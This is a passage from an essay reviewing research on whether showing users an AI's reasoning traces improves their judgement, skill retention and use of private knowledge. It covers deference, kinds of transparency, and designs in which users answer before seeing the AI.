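In the model, a person who makes this mistake still benefits from AI when the person and the AI have little information in common. When they share more, a weak AI can leave the person worse off than no AI, because the harm from double-counting outweighs the benefit of the new information. A trace that names its sources could help people notice the overlap, but the model doesn't test whether they would.

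### Can the person judge the result, and keep the skill?

Seeing an AI's reasoning has mostly failed to help people judge the work they do with it. In a study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants overestimated their scores whether or not they saw the reasoning. Cohen and colleagues found a similar problem when they separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They asked 27 people to solve picture puzzles first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, which was either a short text or an image highlighting what had influenced the AI.

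People solved 37.0% of the puzzles correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After they saw the explanation, accuracy was almost unchanged at 48.8%, but average confidence rose slightly, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. Explanations seem least useful for this kind of puzzle.

There is much less evidence on whether people keep their skills. None of the experiments described so far on visible AI reasoning tested people again later without the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their estimates don't cover learning or skill retention, and cite a 2025 study of high-school mathematics in which Bastani and colleagues reported that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning.

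The philosopher Andy Clark told New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading", meaning that handing mental work to devices might lead people to do less themselves and then hand over more. Visible reasoning might teach people a method they can use alone if they follow each step, but those who only skim it might mistake the AI's competence for their own. Researchers could find out by giving people weeks of practice with different displays of the AI's reasoning, then testing all of them without AI.

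### The case for showing more

Three premises support showing people more of an AI's reasoning:

1. It gives people and AI more common ground.
2. It lets people correct mistakes before later work depends on them.
3. It shows people where their own knowledge belongs and lets them add it.

The premise about common ground is only partly right, because a trace passes information only from the assistant to the reader. After reading it, the woman knows that the assistant compared two connections, but the assistant still has no information about her grandmother or about which parts of the comparison she understood. If the trace is unfaithful, it may not even show her what produced the recommendation. She and the assistant start to build common ground when she can reply and the assistant uses her reply.

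Correcting a mistake early helps when it would otherwise spread or do irreversible damage. But the user has to spot the mistake, which people do unreliably. They also have to be able to change the run, and the change has to affect the answer. Agents correct about half of their errors without help, so some early corrections only save a few steps.

The most distinctive benefit is that users can contribute what only they know, which the AI cannot supply by checking its own work. This depends more on giving users an opportunity to contribute than on showing them a longer trace. Hippo's users, for example, contributed more when they had specific questions to answer. Nobody has yet shown that such contributions lead to better decisions.

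A longer text is therefore not enough for any of the three premises to hold. They are more plausible when users can interact with the AI's reasoning than when they can only read it.

### The case against

The case against showing more of the process is that people have limited attention, so a long trace can hide the step that matters. Orderly or confident reasoning can also persuade them whether the answer is right or wrong, and they may then defer to the AI instead of weighing the question themselves.

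Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues focus on deference in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026). They conclude that asking models to give users reasons for their outputs "should be actively discouraged" and that AI literacy training should warn against it. They accept that reasoning traces can make a model more accurate and easier to moderate, but they object to presenting the reasons to users as an explanation.

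Lack and colleagues argue that phrases in a trace such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the AI look like something that thinks, and therefore like something that could take over a judgement. That isn't enough to make people defer to it, because people can think too, and nobody would ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. People defer if they also believe that the AI is more capable than they are, a belief that Lack and colleagues trace to decades of claims about machines outperforming humans.

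Lack and colleagues use the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory of authority to explain why this matters. On a strict version of the theory, an authority's view replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. Such deference can be reasonable when the authority has earned it, as a good doctor has. Lack and colleagues think an AI earns it only if users understand what it can and can't do. A trace that may not reflect what produced the answer doesn't give them that understanding. In one study they cite, some participants saw an AI explanation that conflicted with medical facts and responded that "the model must know something I don't".

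They also argue that faithful traces would not solve the problem, because a user may still accept a wrong answer when the trace accurately describes how the model reached it. They compare AI to medicine, where doctors often prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works because good trials have shown that it works. On this view, evidence of how often an AI is right, and in which kinds of cases, is a better basis for trust than an account of its reasoning.

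Lack and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiment. They say that traces don't "necessarily" increase deference but provide cues that make it possible. Much of the evidence they cite concerns other kinds of explanation, and they note that the results vary with expertise. In one set of experiments on skin conditions, explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes.

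The experiments on language models give the argument only mixed support. Explanations lowered the medical students' accuracy when the AI was wrong, as Lack and colleagues would expect. But Palod and colleagues' participants accepted more right answers when they saw a full trace, and no more wrong ones. Lack and colleagues think traces shouldn't be treated as explanations until there is proof that they help people reject wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues found a little evidence of this kind using law-school questions, though for explanations and not traces.

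Hiding the AI's reasons might not stop people from deferring to it either. The medical students overrated the AI even when it gave only a diagnosis, and an answer without reasons gives users nothing to check. The argument also applies less to an action trace. A record that the assistant opened the weekday timetable doesn't make it look wise, and the woman can compare that record with the date on her invitation.

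### Looking through a tool and looking into it

Philosophers use "transparency" for two different things, and visible reasoning involves both. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, call one of them *reflective transparency*, which means being able to see into a system and inspect how it works. People who call for transparent AI usually want this kind. The other is *transparency-in-use*, which means that users can attend to a task without noticing the tool, as people do when they read with glasses.

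A tool can have either kind without the other. Andrada and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who points out that someone may understand a broken device perfectly but be unable to use it smoothly, or may use a working device smoothly without any idea how it works.

Looking through a tool matters most to philosophers who think that tools can be part of the mind. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that minds extend into objects such as shopping lists and photo albums. (Andy Clark is not the psychologist Herbert Clark, who studied grounding in conversation.) In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies the idea to AI, arguing that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" from biological and other resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about AI's threats and promises.

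If Clark is right, handing some thinking to an AI isn't a failure in itself. Someone who stopped to inspect every line of their shopping list would get little use from it. But a shopping list contains what its owner wrote, whereas an AI's answer can contain claims that its user has never considered, so using the answer without inspecting it is riskier. Clark himself worries that people who think with online services are vulnerable if those services become unavailable.

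Reasoning traces can blur the two kinds of transparency. A trace is supposed to let users look into the system, but if it reads smoothly, they may follow it as if it were their own thinking and look through it to the conclusion. They would then feel that they had inspected the reasoning when they had only relied on it.

How much a user should notice an AI while using it also depends on what the AI is doing. In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, Wheeler separates machines that normally work without a user, such as self-driving cars, from those that work closely with one, such as many phone apps. An assistant that helps the woman draft a speech is more like the phone app, and constant checks would interrupt her writing. If the assistant spends half an hour booking travel on its own, she isn't using it to think, so there is no flow for its questions to interrupt.

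Andrada and colleagues add a third idea, *transformational transparency*, which means being able to see how a technology is changing its user. People who rely on satellite navigation, for example, may get worse at finding their way and not notice. Even a perfect reasoning trace would not show an AI's users this kind of change, because it describes the AI and not the person reading it. They would learn more by occasionally trying the task without the AI.

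### Answering before the AI does

One way to keep people from accepting an AI's answer without examining it is to make them think before they see it. Designs that do this, called *cognitive forcing functions*, often ask the user to commit to an answer first. In a 2021 paper, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that these designs can reduce overreliance. But Lack and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that people tend to prefer settings that require only a superficial review.

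Fernandes and colleagues also recommend deliberate friction, such as asking users to estimate an answer's accuracy before they accept it. Their full-trace group had to press a button to see the AI's answer. This was meant to add such friction, but people in that group still overestimated their scores.

This was a weak test of answering first, because the button appeared only after the trace, when people had already read the argument that led to the AI's answer. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that this argument may have anchored people's judgement. People also did not have to write down an answer before pressing the button.

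Committing to an answer can also make people rely on AI too little. In Cohen and colleagues' three-stage experiment, participants answered before seeing the AI's answer. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but got only 49.8% right after seeing its answers, so they must have rejected many of its correct answers. For each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a scale of 1 to 5, the odds that they would switch to a conflicting AI answer were about 42% lower.

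Nobody in that experiment saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment can't show whether committing to an answer caused the stubbornness. But Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers also made too little use of confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. A step that makes people like them more attached to their first opinion could lead them to use those predictions even less.

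### Why answering first didn't save private knowledge

The hiring experiment seems to count against the advice to have people answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Everyone in it made a prediction first, yet those who then read the AI's reasoning still made less use of information that only they had. There are several ways to reconcile this result with that advice.

All three groups answered first, so Chen and colleagues could compare different amounts of reasoning but couldn't test whether the order mattered. People still gained at least 15 points of accuracy from their private knowledge, and they might have gained less without a first prediction. Answering first could therefore protect some, but not all, of that knowledge.

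A first answer also leaves out the reasons behind it. Participants recorded "hire" or "don't hire", but not "she was rude in the interview". When the AI disagreed, they had only a verdict to compare with its reasoned argument. Similarly, it doesn't help the baker to write down 140 before she sees the algorithm's prediction if she then averages the two numbers, because averaging leaves out her reasons for choosing 140.

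This suggests asking for a different kind of first contribution. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that people estimate how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of giving their own forecast. The baker would answer "add 40" one week and "add nothing" the next. The paper proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that this makes predictions more accurate because it keeps out some of the random error in people's own forecasts.

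The order of events may also matter. In the hiring experiment, the AI's argument came just before the final decision. An interface could ask again at that point whether the user knows anything the argument left out. Or the user could tell the AI what they know before it makes a recommendation, so that they don't have to defend that knowledge against a finished argument. Chen and colleagues suggest studying an AI that asks for such knowledge first.

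An experiment could separate these explanations by repeating the hiring task with four groups. The first would see the AI's reasoning straight away. The second would make a prediction before seeing it. The third would instead start by writing down what the AI didn't know and how much that information should count. The fourth would do the same as the third, but the AI would receive what they wrote and reason again. If the third group did better than the second, what people wrote would matter, not only that they committed to something first. If the fourth group did best, it would matter that the AI could use what people wrote.

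In the wedding example, the woman would write "my grandmother can't manage stairs" before she saw any trains, instead of naming the train she would choose. But as Chen and colleagues point out, people can supply private knowledge only if they are aware of it, realise that the AI lacks it and can put it into words. She may not think of stairs until she reads that the journey involves a change. If so, she needs another chance to add information once the assistant has a route to show her.
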